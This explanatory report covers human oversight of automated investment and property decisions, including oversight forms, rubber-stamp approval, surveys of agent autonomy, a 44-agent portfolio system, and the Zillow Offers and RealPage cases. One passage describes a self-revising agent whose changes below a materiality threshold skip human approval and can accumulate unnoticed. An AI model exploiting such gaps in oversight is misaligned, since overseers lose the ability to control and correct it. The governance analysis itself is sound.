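# Human oversight of automated investment and asset-management decisions

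## What does it mean for a system to drive an investment decision?

Investment management means deciding what to do with assets, usually on behalf of their owners, such as which shares a pension fund holds, when a property company sells a building, or what rent it asks for an empty floor. Software has long supplied figures for these decisions, and some software now also proposes actions or carries them out. Human oversight refers to the ways people keep control of these systems. One is human review, in which a person examines a proposed action before it takes effect and can refuse it. People can also set limits beforehand or monitor actions afterwards.

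A recommendation is a system's proposal to buy, sell, reprice, refinance or inspect an asset. The system drives the decision when its recommendation takes effect unless somebody intervenes, which can be the case even when a person signs every recommendation. Whether the signature changes anything depends on what the signer knows, what they can do, and when in the process they sign.

### From a price to a trade

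A hypothetical pension fund has £100 million, 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. Its trustees have told the manager to restore that mix whenever shares exceed 65% of the total.

The data are market prices. Over some months the shares gain 30% and bond prices don't change, so the fund now holds £78 million of shares in a total of £118 million, or 66.1%. Crossing the 65% line is the signal. The software then recommends selling £7.2 million of shares and putting the money into bonds, which would bring the split back to 60/40. At the approval stage, a portfolio manager may review the order and release it, or a program may check it against a maximum order size and release it without her. Another program often handles execution, splitting the sale into small orders to avoid pushing the price down. Finally, a person or more software monitors the result by checking what price the fund got and whether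 the new holdings match the plan.

A person can intervene at any of these steps. An analyst can query a price that looks wrong, and a trader can halt the sale halfway through. Firms have traditionally divided these roles among several people. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on the blog of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, describes the usual arrangement: portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge them, investment committees approve allocations and compliance staff review the activity afterwards. The post mainly argues that once software starts the trades, the decision that matters is how the system is designed.

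The pension fund shows this. Whoever set the 65% threshold and the 60% target had already determined when the fund would sell and how much. The manager who approves the order on the day has little left to decide, unless the data are wrong or conditions have changed in a way the rule doesn't cover.

### The same steps for an office building

For an office building that earns £2 million a year after costs, the data are leases, repair bills and the prices of similar buildings nearby, which may be few and many months old. A common way to estimate the building's value is to divide its income by the yearly return that buyers demand. That gives £40 million at 5% and £33.3 million at 6%, so a model that raises its estimate of the return from 5% to 6% cuts the value by a sixth. The signals might be this lower value and a second model's prediction that the largest tenant may stop paying. The recommendation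 might then be to sell, to refinance the loan before it falls due, or to offer the tenant a lower rent in exchange for a longer lease.

A committee would normally decide whether to approve a sale this size, based on a written case. Execution takes weeks or months, during which surveyors inspect the building, lawyers read the leases, and the buyer's lender seeks its own valuation. Any of them could catch an error the committee missed, but none of them is responsible for asking whether the owner should sell at all. Monitoring afterwards means comparing the price with later sales or, if the owner kept the building, tracking rents and vacancies.

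Some property decisions lack these natural pauses. An owner of several thousand flats can let software change the asking rents overnight, and that chain looks much more like the share portfolio's.

### Kinds of system

The pension fund's program uses rule-based rebalancing, the simplest kind. It does not learn from data, and anyone who reads the rule can predict what it will do.

Statistical trading models use past prices and other data to estimate which securities are likely to outperform others. Their edge on any single trade may be very small, and the profit comes from making many trades. This makes it difficult to review trades one at a time, because a sound recommendation and a poor one can look alike and either can lose money.

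An automated valuation model estimates what a property is worth from its features and from the prices of comparable properties. It has more comparable prices to use for houses in a large estate than for an office tower with no close equivalent.

Risk scores estimate how likely a borrower, tenant, company or property is to get into financial trouble, and a score past some threshold becomes a distress signal. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a regional bank that used such signals. Its models identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty paying. That figure doesn't measure how many sound borrowers the models also flagged. The alerts prompted staff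 to approach businesses at risk about new repayment schedules or credit terms, but the bank left the choice of remedy to people.

AI agents built on language models are the newest kind of system. An agent uses tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, with little human direction. It might scan the news, form a view on a company and prepare an order. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence so far of generative AI trading fully on its own, though firms are exploring agents for parts of the work. An "autonomous" system may act on its own at only some steps. The CFA Institute post cites AlphaGPT, a system at the investment firm Man Group that generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. As described, AlphaGPT is autonomous at the signal step, but this doesn't show that it can place an order.

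### Forms of oversight

Section 3.7 of the June 2026 consultation report sets out six common forms of human oversight. The definitions below follow the Financial Stability Board's, and the investment examples are illustrations.

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision before it takes effect | A committee votes on each building that a model proposes to sell |
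| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control, with AI helping them to monitor and decide | A second model scans a fund's trades and alerts a risk officer, who chooses the response |
| Human-on-the-loop | Let the system act, and step in periodically or when needed | A rebalancing program trades by itself and calls the manager when its price data look unreliable |
| Human-in-command | Set the system's scope, limits and degree of autonomy, without approving single decisions | A committee allows an agent to trade only large-company shares, up to 1% of the fund a day |
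| Kill switch | Halt the system or cut back what it can do | A trading desk disables an algorithm that is sending duplicate orders |
| Contestability | Appeal against an output and seek redress | A tenant challenges the risk score behind a refusal to renew a lease |

A firm can use several of these at once. They differ most in when the person acts. Under human-in-command, the person acts before the first trade, while contestability begins after someone has a grievance. Only human-in-the-loop always puts a person between a recommendation and its execution, and the Financial Stability Board suggests it for cases where accuracy matters more than speed. But The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says that continuous human monitoring of individual agent decisions becomes impractical as agents multiply.

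An approval trigger lets the system run alone until it meets a stated condition, then pauses it until a human approves. The consultation's examples include human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value. The final guidance of October 2026 gave such triggers more prominence, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A hard limit is a cruder rule, set outside the model, that blocks an action whether or not anyone is watching. The industry uses these terms loosely. A law-firm article on Mondaq, drawing on a 2025 survey of AI in financial services by the Institute of International Finance and the accountancy firm EY, groups "hard blocks" with kill switches, although a maximum order size stops a single order and a kill switch stops the system that keeps sending them.

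Shankar S, an individual respondent to the consultation, pointed out a weakness in human-on-the-loop oversight. In the Board's own examples, the person steps in when the system reports low confidence in its output, or when software detects that a customer is frustrated, so the alert comes from the system being supervised. A valuation model that is badly wrong but reports high confidence would never trigger an alert. Shankar proposes testing whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees, which seems a good test. An independent check could be a second price feed for the share portfolio, or a surveyor who has not seen the model's figure for the office building.

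Monitoring also requires a usable record. In its response to the same consultation, JPMorgan Chase argued that firms should be able to attribute an agent's actions and distinguish them from those of people or ordinary software. Without that ability, a risk officer looking at a strange trade cannot tell whom or what to investigate.

### When approval is only nominal

A firm can have a person approve every decision and still have very little oversight. The Financial Stability Board considers oversight meaningful only where people have sufficient "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and it lists the belief that human involvement alone makes oversight effective as a common misconception.

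A reviewer who receives 400 recommended trades in a four-hour morning has 36 seconds for each. Even if she is an excellent analyst, she lacks the ability to judge a recommendation in that time without the data behind it. With more time, she may still lack authority, if a superior routinely reverses her refusals. Incentive is harder to see from outside. She is blamed personally if she blocks a trade that would have made money, but if she approves one that fails, she can blame the model, which everybody else trusted too. Approving is therefore safer for her, whether or not it is safer for the client. Nothing then counteracts automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

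To address this, the consultation proposes that firms reward the quality of oversight decisions, track each override (a person's decision to reject or change a recommendation) and investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modification. But a reviewer who approves 99% of recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the system may be good enough that she has little to refuse. To tell which, a firm would need to know how she handles bad recommendations as well as her approval rate.

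A person who carefully reviews each decision can still miss a risk that comes from many decisions together. The CFA Institute post describes a portfolio that slowly builds up a concentrated risk although no single trade breaches a limit. For example, forty purchases, each worth 0.5% of a fund, could put a fifth of it into companies that depend on the same customer, and every purchase might pass a careful review. To notice the risk, someone has to look at the whole portfolio and at how the system behaves over months.

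The same post warns of "governance drift", in which a firm gives a system more freedom without strengthening oversight to match. Staff may widen a limit to reduce overrides and never narrow it again, or extend the system to new uses because it seems to work. Over a few years, a real review can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should.

### How shares and buildings differ

A program can buy and sell a heavily traded share within seconds, thousands of times a day, while an office building may change hands once in a decade. A person can therefore approve each building sale but often can't approve each trade. Rent-setting falls in between, since a large landlord sets many rents and can change them quickly.

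A property committee has time to think, but it has less to check a price against than someone reviewing share trades, and this matters at least as much. A listed share has a public price that anyone can compare with the model's inputs. The comparison will not show whether the forecast behind a trade is right, but it will expose a wrong price or a misplaced decimal point almost at once. Between sales, a building's value is only an estimate, and if the reviewer's only benchmark is another estimate from similar data, both can be wrong for years.

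Undoing a mistaken trade in a liquid share is usually cheap. If a fund buys £1 million of stock in error and sells it at a price 0.1% lower, it loses £1,000 plus fees. Reversing the sale of a building requires the buyer to agree to sell it back, and incurs a second round of taxes and legal costs. Mistakes with rarely traded shares in small companies are also harder to undo. This comparison applies only to single decisions, because a faulty trading program can repeat a cheap mistake many thousands of times before anyone checks, and its own selling can drive down the price the fund gets when it exits.

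A poor share trade mostly hurts the fund's clients, who chose the manager or had a trustee choose for them, but a decision about a building also affects its tenants, who had no part in choosing the owner's software. A rent increase or a refused renewal can force a family out of its home or a shop out of its premises, and they may not get the place back if the owner later discovers that the model was wrong. Being able to contest a decision may matter more to tenants than any review inside the owner's firm.

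### Managing other people's money

A manager who invests for others is a fiduciary, someone bound to put the client's interests first. The professional code cited in the CFA Institute post calls for members to show loyalty, prudence and care, and to have a "reasonable and adequate basis" for each investment action. These duties still apply when software starts the trade, because the client hired the manager, and the manager chose the system, set its limits and took the fee. Software cannot compensate anyone or lose a licence. If responsibility passed to the software, a firm could shed its duties by automating, and would have the most reason to do so where the risk of harm was greatest.

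The Financial Stability Board also holds that institutions and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and at the Board consider it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. The CFA Institute post recounts a case in which the firm was held accountable. A researcher at the investment manager Two Sigma altered live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. The firm settled charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for $90 million in January 2025, and the regulator blamed inadequate internal controls. Trust in the model's forecasts would not have excused the failure, because it came from a person changing the system.

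The post holds that accountability in such firms becomes "distributed across design, approval, and oversight". Sharing responsibility among many people can easily leave no one responsible. The Financial Stability Board would have firms document which staff are responsible at each stage of a system's life. A portfolio manager can fairly be asked why she let a system make thousands of trades, within what limits, and what she would have needed to see before switching it off, even if it may seem harsh to hold her to account for the trades themselves when she could not have examined them.

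## How much do these systems decide on their own today?

Financial firms have quickly adopted AI agents, mostly as assistants, and very few let an agent trade. But older programs have bought and sold securities for decades without anyone approving each order. Most of these programs are not agents, so survey questions about agents don't cover them.

### What UK firms told their regulators

On 26 October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 86% of them used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but some of the rise may reflect changes in the mix of firms and the scope of the survey.

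Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The firms reported four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent does | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Helps a person who decides | 80% | 84 |
| Action within rules | Executes actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
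| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Initiates and executes actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150%, so firms could apparently report more than one level. Nearly half the firms have agents that execute actions within rules, which implies that nobody has to approve each action. The 2% figure that press and law-firm summaries lead with, which represents two firms, therefore understates how often agents act without approval. Most of these actions are probably minor, since the most common agents are for coding and office productivity. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting their plans for the coming year.

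These are percentages of firms, and the percentages of decisions could be quite different. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly material. Broadly autonomous agents could matter much more than the 2% figure suggests if either of the two firms that have them is among those ten, and less if both firms are small. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also points out that the results describe only the firms that took part. Firms with agents may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire about them.

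An agent that acts within rules still needs monitoring after launch. Of the firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Firms also knew much less about the systems they bought. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers, and that outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems. A firm can therefore set narrow rules for an agent and still have trouble noticing when it goes wrong.

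### Other surveys, and what they mean by autonomy

Mercer, an investment consultancy, surveyed 131 asset managers around the world in February and March 2026. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that 55% had integrated AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, and another 27% were running pilots. Only 5% used it for "autonomous or semi-autonomous decision-making for investment recommendations or trades". Because that category also covers semi-autonomous systems and recommendations, the share that lets AI trade by itself is presumably smaller. The managers mostly used AI earlier in the process, to generate ideas and to work through documents and outside data. While 69% reported greater efficiency, only 8% reported better returns, so few yet have evidence that AI chooses investments well.

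Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. According to the Chinese-language news report *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* from HK01, 30% used agentic AI in their operations and 25% were piloting it, with varying degrees of autonomy and human involvement. The uses included some trading-related activities, as well as software development and document drafting. All the reported percentages are multiples of five, which suggests that they refer to the 20 institutions, so 30% would mean six.

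A June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems to contradict these findings. According to CIO Dive, 62% of the financial firms surveyed had deployed agents, and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, against 2% in the UK. The samples differ, but a gap this large more likely comes from what the report counts as "autonomy". If the word covers anything an agent does without asking first, the comparable UK figure is the 46% with agents acting within rules, and most of the gap disappears.

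The word "deployed" is used almost as loosely. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that around 21% of firms have taken agents beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks these are mostly fintech companies, whose products have regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in.

### What the big trading firms allow

The Financial Times reported on 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is consistent with public comments from some of these firms. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* covers an October conference in New York where executives described agents doing a good deal of research. Some investment teams at Citadel have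 built AI versions of themselves that research independently. But Citadel encourages its fundamental investors, who study companies rather than rely on statistical models, to use AI to challenge their ideas, not to form the investment case. Greg Bond, chief investment officer of Man Group, the firm behind AlphaGPT, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to depend too heavily on AI output.

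Firms are holding back partly for practical reasons. In Mercer's survey, 69% of managers cited problems with data and 59% cited regulation. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, in which participants said cautious risk departments may be delaying AI projects. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was right. Several said the usual way of validating a model, which depends on understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as the number of agents grew.

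Firms could overcome some of these obstacles fairly soon, and 91% of the managers Mercer surveyed planned to use more AI within a year. The low trading figures are for 2026 and may soon rise.

### Programs that already trade

An execution algorithm carries out a trade that someone else has chosen. For example, a trader who wants 200,000 shares might tell the program to buy them during the day, to stay below 10% of the market's volume and to pay no more than £5.10 a share. The program decides when to send each order, how large to make it and often which exchange to use. If it buys in lots of 400 shares, it sends 500 orders. The trader can stop the program at any point but has approved only the instruction, not the individual orders.

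In a systematic fund, a program also chooses what to buy. A simple trend-following fund might buy any futures contract that trades above its average price over the past 200 days and sell it when the price drops below that average. Staff choose the markets, the rule and the amount of risk, and they may check the day's orders for bad data. They don't normally ask whether each trade is a good idea, because the fund exists to follow the rule.

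A robo-adviser does something similar for individual savers. They enter their goals and how much they could bear to lose, and the system assigns them a mix of funds and rebalances when the mix drifts. The customer consents once, when opening the account, and individual trades may then go through without anyone looking at them.

The CFA Institute post separates traditional AI, which informs decisions, from agentic AI, which executes them, and gives the example of a portfolio that rebalances when volatility shifts. But a fund can do that with a formula, and software was executing decisions like this long before language models. Suppose a fund aims for volatility of 10% a year and holds only shares. If the measured volatility of shares doubles from 10% to 20%, the formula halves the holding and moves the rest into cash.

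Predictability seems a better way to tell the two apart. A committee that approves a predictable formula has in effect approved the trades, as the pension fund's trustees did with their 65% threshold. An agent that trades on its reading of the news might act differently on the same facts tomorrow, so approving its instructions gives much less assurance about its trades. Trading models that learn from data fall in between. They may respond to the same inputs the same way every time, but people can't easily predict that response by reading the model.

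This explains how a firm can let an algorithm send thousands of orders a day but forbid an agent to send any. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs both offer clients execution algorithms, and Citadel and Bridgewater have long used quantitative models to choose positions, so the reported ban presumably applies to the newer kind of AI. A systematic fund whose programs trade all day could also truthfully tell the Bank of England that it has no agents executing trades.

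### A portfolio assembled by agents

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, describe how agents could take over the analysis behind a large investor's main decision, which is how to divide its money among asset classes. All three co-founded the firm Altbridge, so this is a developer's account of its own design, not an independent test. In the September 2026 version, the system has 44 agents and covers 18 asset classes, such as shares in large US companies, government bonds and gold.

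People begin by writing an investment policy statement, the document in which an institution records its objectives and limits. The agents then work through six steps:

1. A macro agent classifies the economy as in expansion, late-cycle, recession or recovery.
2. One agent for each asset class estimates its return and volatility and writes a memo to justify the estimates.
3. A covariance agent estimates how the asset classes move together.
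4. Twenty-one portfolio-construction agents each propose a portfolio. Nineteen apply established methods, from equal weights to complex optimisation. One searches the literature for a method that the others don't use, and one builds a portfolio as different as possible from the rest, subject to a minimum ratio of return to risk.
5. A risk-officer agent scores the proposals. Each of the 21 agents reviews two others, then ranks its five favourites and flags the worst. The five highest-ranked agents revise their proposals.
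6. A chief-investment-officer agent combines the proposals into one portfolio and writes a memo for the board.

The language model's judgement has a large effect in the second step. In a run from March 2026, the methods for estimating the return on US growth shares gave figures between 3.2% and 13.3% a year, and an automatic blend of them gave 8.2%. The agent classed these shares as expensive, gave 60% of the weight to methods based on valuation, and settled on 6.2%. One rule required its estimate to fall between the lowest and highest figures, but these were ten percentage points apart, so the rule constrained it very little.

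The peer review influenced the result less than its prominence in the design would suggest. The agents ranked maximum diversification first, but it received 3.1% of the final blend, compared with 2.7% for the method ranked last. Weighting assets by market value ranked 19th and received the largest share, 11.1%. The five top-ranked methods made up 22.1% of the blend, slightly less than the 23.8% they would have had if all 21 methods had counted equally.

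Ang and colleagues defend this divergence as intentional. They see the review as a way to find errors, bring out dissent and force revisions, while the chief-investment-officer agent favoured portfolios close to the average of all 21 because it rated return forecasts as unreliable at the time. That argument is reasonable, but a trustee who hears that 21 agents reviewed and voted on one another's work could easily think the vote chose the portfolio.

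Nobody yet knows whether the portfolios are good investments. Investors usually test a method on past data, but a language model's training data includes what happened next, so its forecasts may partly reproduce outcomes from that data. The paper describes steps to reduce this problem but does not claim to have removed it. The same problem may affect a JPMorgan simulation reported in eMarketer's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*. Every agent tested beat the bank's existing rules-based framework after adjusting for risk. JPMorgan itself warned that such tests are not evidence of consistent success in live markets, and said that the technology should complement human expertise.

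### Where people stay in control of the agents

Under the policy statement, the agents may invest only in the listed asset classes and may not exceed a 6% cap on tracking error, a measure of how far the portfolio's returns are likely to stray from those of a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. But they can miss the targets for return, volatility and maximum loss if they explain why in the board memo, and the investment committee then approves or rejects the deviation.

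The March run missed two of the soft targets. Expected volatility was 7.5%, below the target range of 8% to 12%, and the portfolio's worst fall in a simulation over 1996–2026 was 25.6%, above the 25% limit. Tracking error was 2.4%, well below the cap.

Ang and colleagues write that this arrangement keeps a human in the loop "at the point of every consequential deviation", but some consequential choices are not deviations. Cutting the forecast for US growth shares by two percentage points broke no limit, and neither did favouring portfolios near the average. A committee can question such choices if it notices them in the memo, though no rule requires it to approve them separately. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that a committee might rubber-stamp the memo, and they suggest making it record a response to each flagged deviation, which would help only with the flagged items.

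People have less say over how the system changes itself. After each rebalancing, another agent compares past forecasts with actual returns and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. A person must approve changes above a "materiality threshold", and the system makes smaller ones on its own. It cannot alter the policy statement or the compliance files, and it logs every change. As with a limit on single trades, many small changes can stay below the threshold and still add up to a large one. Periodically reviewing the whole log would be a sensible precaution.

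An institution can give the agents more or less freedom by changing the policy statement, for example by tightening the cap on tracking error or setting a minimum holding for an asset class. The six steps end with a recommended portfolio and a memo, before any trading. As in the surveys, agents do the analysis and people decide whether to act on it. The paper also warns that agents built on one language model may share its errors, so the committee may be getting fewer independent opinions than it seems.

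### What property owners automate

None of the surveys above sampled landlords or property managers as a group, so their percentages can't be applied to property. The agents in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* handle property only through funds of listed real-estate companies, which have public prices and made up 1.4% of the final portfolio. Much of the public information about building-management software comes from the companies that sell it, and their claims need careful reading. A vendor might truthfully say its assistant handles nine in ten enquiries from prospective tenants, even though staff still decide on every tenancy. An independent test would have to compare similar buildings with and without the software, and count errors as well as hours saved.

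Leasing and maintenance are the easiest areas to let software act in. An assistant can answer questions about a flat and book a viewing, and another program can sort repair requests and send a plumber. Most mistakes are easy to fix, since someone can rebook the viewing or send the plumber home. A missed emergency is more serious, such as a gas leak that the program files as a routine heating fault. A landlord could reasonably let the program schedule ordinary repairs but have it send any request that mentions gas or fire straight to a person. Setting rents is also easy to automate, but errors there affect many tenants at once.

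Lease-reading software extracts dates, rents and conditions from long contracts and puts them in a table. The task seems clerical, but errors in it can affect later investment decisions. For example, a tenant might pay £500,000 of an office building's £2 million annual income and have the right to leave in 2028, but the software records 2030. A program used for underwriting, which means working out what the building can earn and how much to pay or lend for it, would then count two years of rent, or £1 million, that the tenant may never pay. A reviewer who checks only the underwriting will probably miss the mistake because 2030 is a plausible date, but one who opens the largest tenant's lease could find it in minutes.

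A program can then compare the price an owner might get for the building today with the income and later sale price expected from keeping it. Its recommendation to hold or sell may depend on the same wrong date. A committee and lawyers still have to review a sale, so they may catch a mistaken recommendation to sell, but they don't review a mistaken recommendation to hold because the owner takes no action.

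## What goes wrong when a model sets property prices and rents?

An owner deciding whether to hold or sell a property needs to know what it would sell for. Software now estimates this for millions of homes and also recommends rents to landlords. Zillow, an American property website, relied on a valuation model to buy houses and lost hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money. The US Justice Department alleged that tenants paid more because of rent-recommendation software sold by RealPage, another American company.

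### How a valuation model works

An automated valuation model uses past sales to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature of a home. A simple version might estimate that an extra square foot adds $150 in a certain suburb and a second bathroom adds $15,000, then add up the values of the features of a house that has not sold. Other versions start from the prices of a few similar houses nearby and adjust for the differences. Newer ones use machine learning to account for combinations of features that a simple sum would miss.

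All property valuation models have to adjust old sale prices for changes in the market. If a similar house sold for $380,000 six months ago and local prices have since risen 5%, the model treats that sale as $399,000. An error in the 5% then affects every estimate in the area.

An analyst measures a model's error by comparing its estimates with later sale prices that were not in its data. Suppose its estimates for five houses are off by −6%, −2%, +1%, +3% and +9%. The median absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 3%. The bias, which is the average with the signs kept, is +1%. A model can have no bias and still misprice individual houses badly, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average.

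Published error figures can make a model look more accurate than it will be in use. Once an owner lists a house, the model can use the asking price, which an agent may have set after walking through the rooms. In 2021 Zillow put the median error of its website's estimates at about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for other homes. A company that buys directly from owners has to price homes before they are listed, so the 7% figure is more relevant, although the company can also question the owner and send an inspector. For office buildings, there may be too few sales to measure the error reliably.

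### Why an unbiased model can still overpay

Suppose a company offers to buy houses at the price its model estimates. The model is unbiased, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, so about two-thirds of its estimates are within 5% of the true value. Owners know what their houses are worth and sell only when the offer is higher.

Half of the offers are too low, and the owners refuse them, so the company buys only houses that it has overvalued. Economists call this adverse selection. For errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average overpayment is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 5%, that is 4%, or $16,000 on a $400,000 house. A test on all houses would not reveal the overpayment, because the average error across all offers is still zero. The company has to measure the error on the houses it bought.

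The overpayment depends on what owners know and want. If their own estimates also have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5%, the average overpayment falls to about 2.8%. Many owners will also accept less than the full value to avoid months of viewings. The table again assumes that owners know the true value, and shows what happens if they accept less or if the company changes its offers.

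| What owners accept | What the company offers | Share of offers accepted | Average price paid, compared with true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above true value | The model's estimate | 50% | 4.0% above |
| Anything above true value | 3% more than the estimate | 73% | 5.3% above |
| Anything above true value | 5% less than the estimate | 16% | 2.6% above |
| Up to 5% below true value | The model's estimate | 84% | 1.4% above |
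| Up to 5% below true value | 5% less than the estimate | 50% | 1.0% below |

Lowering the offers doesn't solve the problem if owners insist on full value, because the company still buys only the houses for which it offers too much. It needs owners who will accept a lower price or pay a fee for convenience. If the company makes 100 offers on $400,000 houses, raising each offer by 3% increases the total overpayment from about $800,000 to $1.5 million, because it pays more per house and buys more houses.

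The owner usually knows things that are missing from the model's data, such as damp in the cellar or a neighbour who plays the drums at night. An inspector can find the damp, so human review could plausibly recover a good part of the 4% if the inspector can lower the offer.

### The collapse of Zillow Offers

Through Zillow Offers, Zillow bought homes, renovated them and resold them. It therefore had to predict prices some months ahead, which is harder than estimating today's value. Errors in predicting the prices of individual houses partly cancel out across a large stock, but a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every house the company holds.

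Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. The first public sign of trouble came on 17 October, when news broke that it would make no new offers for the rest of the year, which the company blamed on a labour shortage. Two weeks later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. Zillow announced on 2 November, a day after that news broke, that it would close its home-buying business.

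In one quarter, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes during that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). That is about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes it bought, nearly twice the overpayment in the worked example. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since such write-downs also allow for the cost of selling. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in three months, and the company planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

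Zillow still had homes under contract when it stopped making new offers, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. By contrast, a fund that distrusts its trading model can usually stop buying shares the same day.

RISMedia (2022) reported that by February 2022 Zillow had sold or agreed to sell more than 85% of its homes, and that its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors they were selling faster and at better prices than projected. So Zillow seems to have forecast prices too high in the summer and too low in the autumn. The Real Deal (2022) put the loss on the business at $880 million and the average loss per home sold at about $25,000, before interest.

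### How much was the model's fault?

Barton blamed the unpredictability of home prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company also said that Zillow Offers would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would take too much capital and make earnings too volatile. Some outsiders were sympathetic, including Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, who said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models".

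The Wall Street Journal published a less flattering account later in November 2021. It reported that managers tried to catch up with Opendoor, a larger rival, in an effort staff called Project Ketchup. They raised offers above what the model and the company's own analysts supported, and they limited the analysts' freedom to question or change prices.

Both accounts could be true. A model trained on past sales tends to lag behind prices in a boom, so its offers in early 2021 may well have been too low to win many homes. Managers would then have had a reason to raise them. When the market cooled over the summer, those increases would have led to overpayment, and the analysts who might have noticed had less power to object.

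Dividing the loss between the model and the managers would require the model's original price for each home, every later change, and the final sale price. For example, if the model estimated $400,000, managers added $12,000, and the home sold for $385,000, $15,000 of the $27,000 shortfall came from the model and $12,000 from the managers. Zillow's announcement contains no such breakdown. The division had already lost about $118 million in the first half of 2021 and $254 million in the first nine months of 2020, so the business was unprofitable before the summer's purchases.

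Opendoor, a rough comparison for Zillow, bought homes with similar technology in the same market and stayed in business, which suggests that Zillow's own decisions mattered. But Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when the housing market turned, so price forecasts can ruin a year's results even for a company that survives. The managers' changes probably made Zillow's loss a good deal larger, though the public figures don't show how much larger.

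### What studies of algorithmic buyers found

Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and colleagues (2020), in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, studied companies like Zillow and Opendoor before the collapse. They found that a simple model based on a home's features explained the companies' prices well. The companies earned a spread of about 5% between buying and selling, and chose markets where homes sold quickly and valuation models made small errors. They then built a model of the market with adverse selection, which showed that owners value a fast offer, but making one leaves the company little time to learn what the data omit about the home.

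In their model, buying and reselling homes was profitable only when the homes were easy to value and resell. The owners of such homes have the least need for a quick buyer. Better valuation technology expanded the business only slightly, because a company that values a home accurately still has to wait for a buyer. In its last full quarter of buying, Zillow bought about three times as many homes as it sold, so it was heavily exposed to delays in reselling.

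In *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, Lindsey Raymond studied how algorithmic buyers affect everyone else. US counties digitised their paper housing records at different times, so algorithms became cheaper to use in some counties before others. She found that investors using algorithms entered after digitisation, while investors who relied on human judgement stayed but moved towards houses that were hard for algorithms to value.

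The algorithmic investors mostly bought homes from minority owners. The average price of minority-owned homes rose by 5%, and the racial gap in home prices shrank by 45%, mostly because other buyers had to pay more to compete. One explanation is that human buyers had been undervaluing these homes.

Buchak and colleagues studied the companies' profits, while Raymond studied the effects on sellers and other buyers. A system can be bad for the firm that uses it and still help the people it deals with, because sellers gain when the company overpays. In both studies, algorithms did best on ordinary houses, which suggests that a firm with few reviewers should assign them to the unusual ones.

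### How RealPage's software recommended rents

RealPage's two main rent-setting programs, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, priced about 3 million American flats. The most detailed public description of them is the government's amended complaint of January 2025, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint quotes internal documents and testimony, but it gives only the government's side, and RealPage settled before the allegations were tested at trial.

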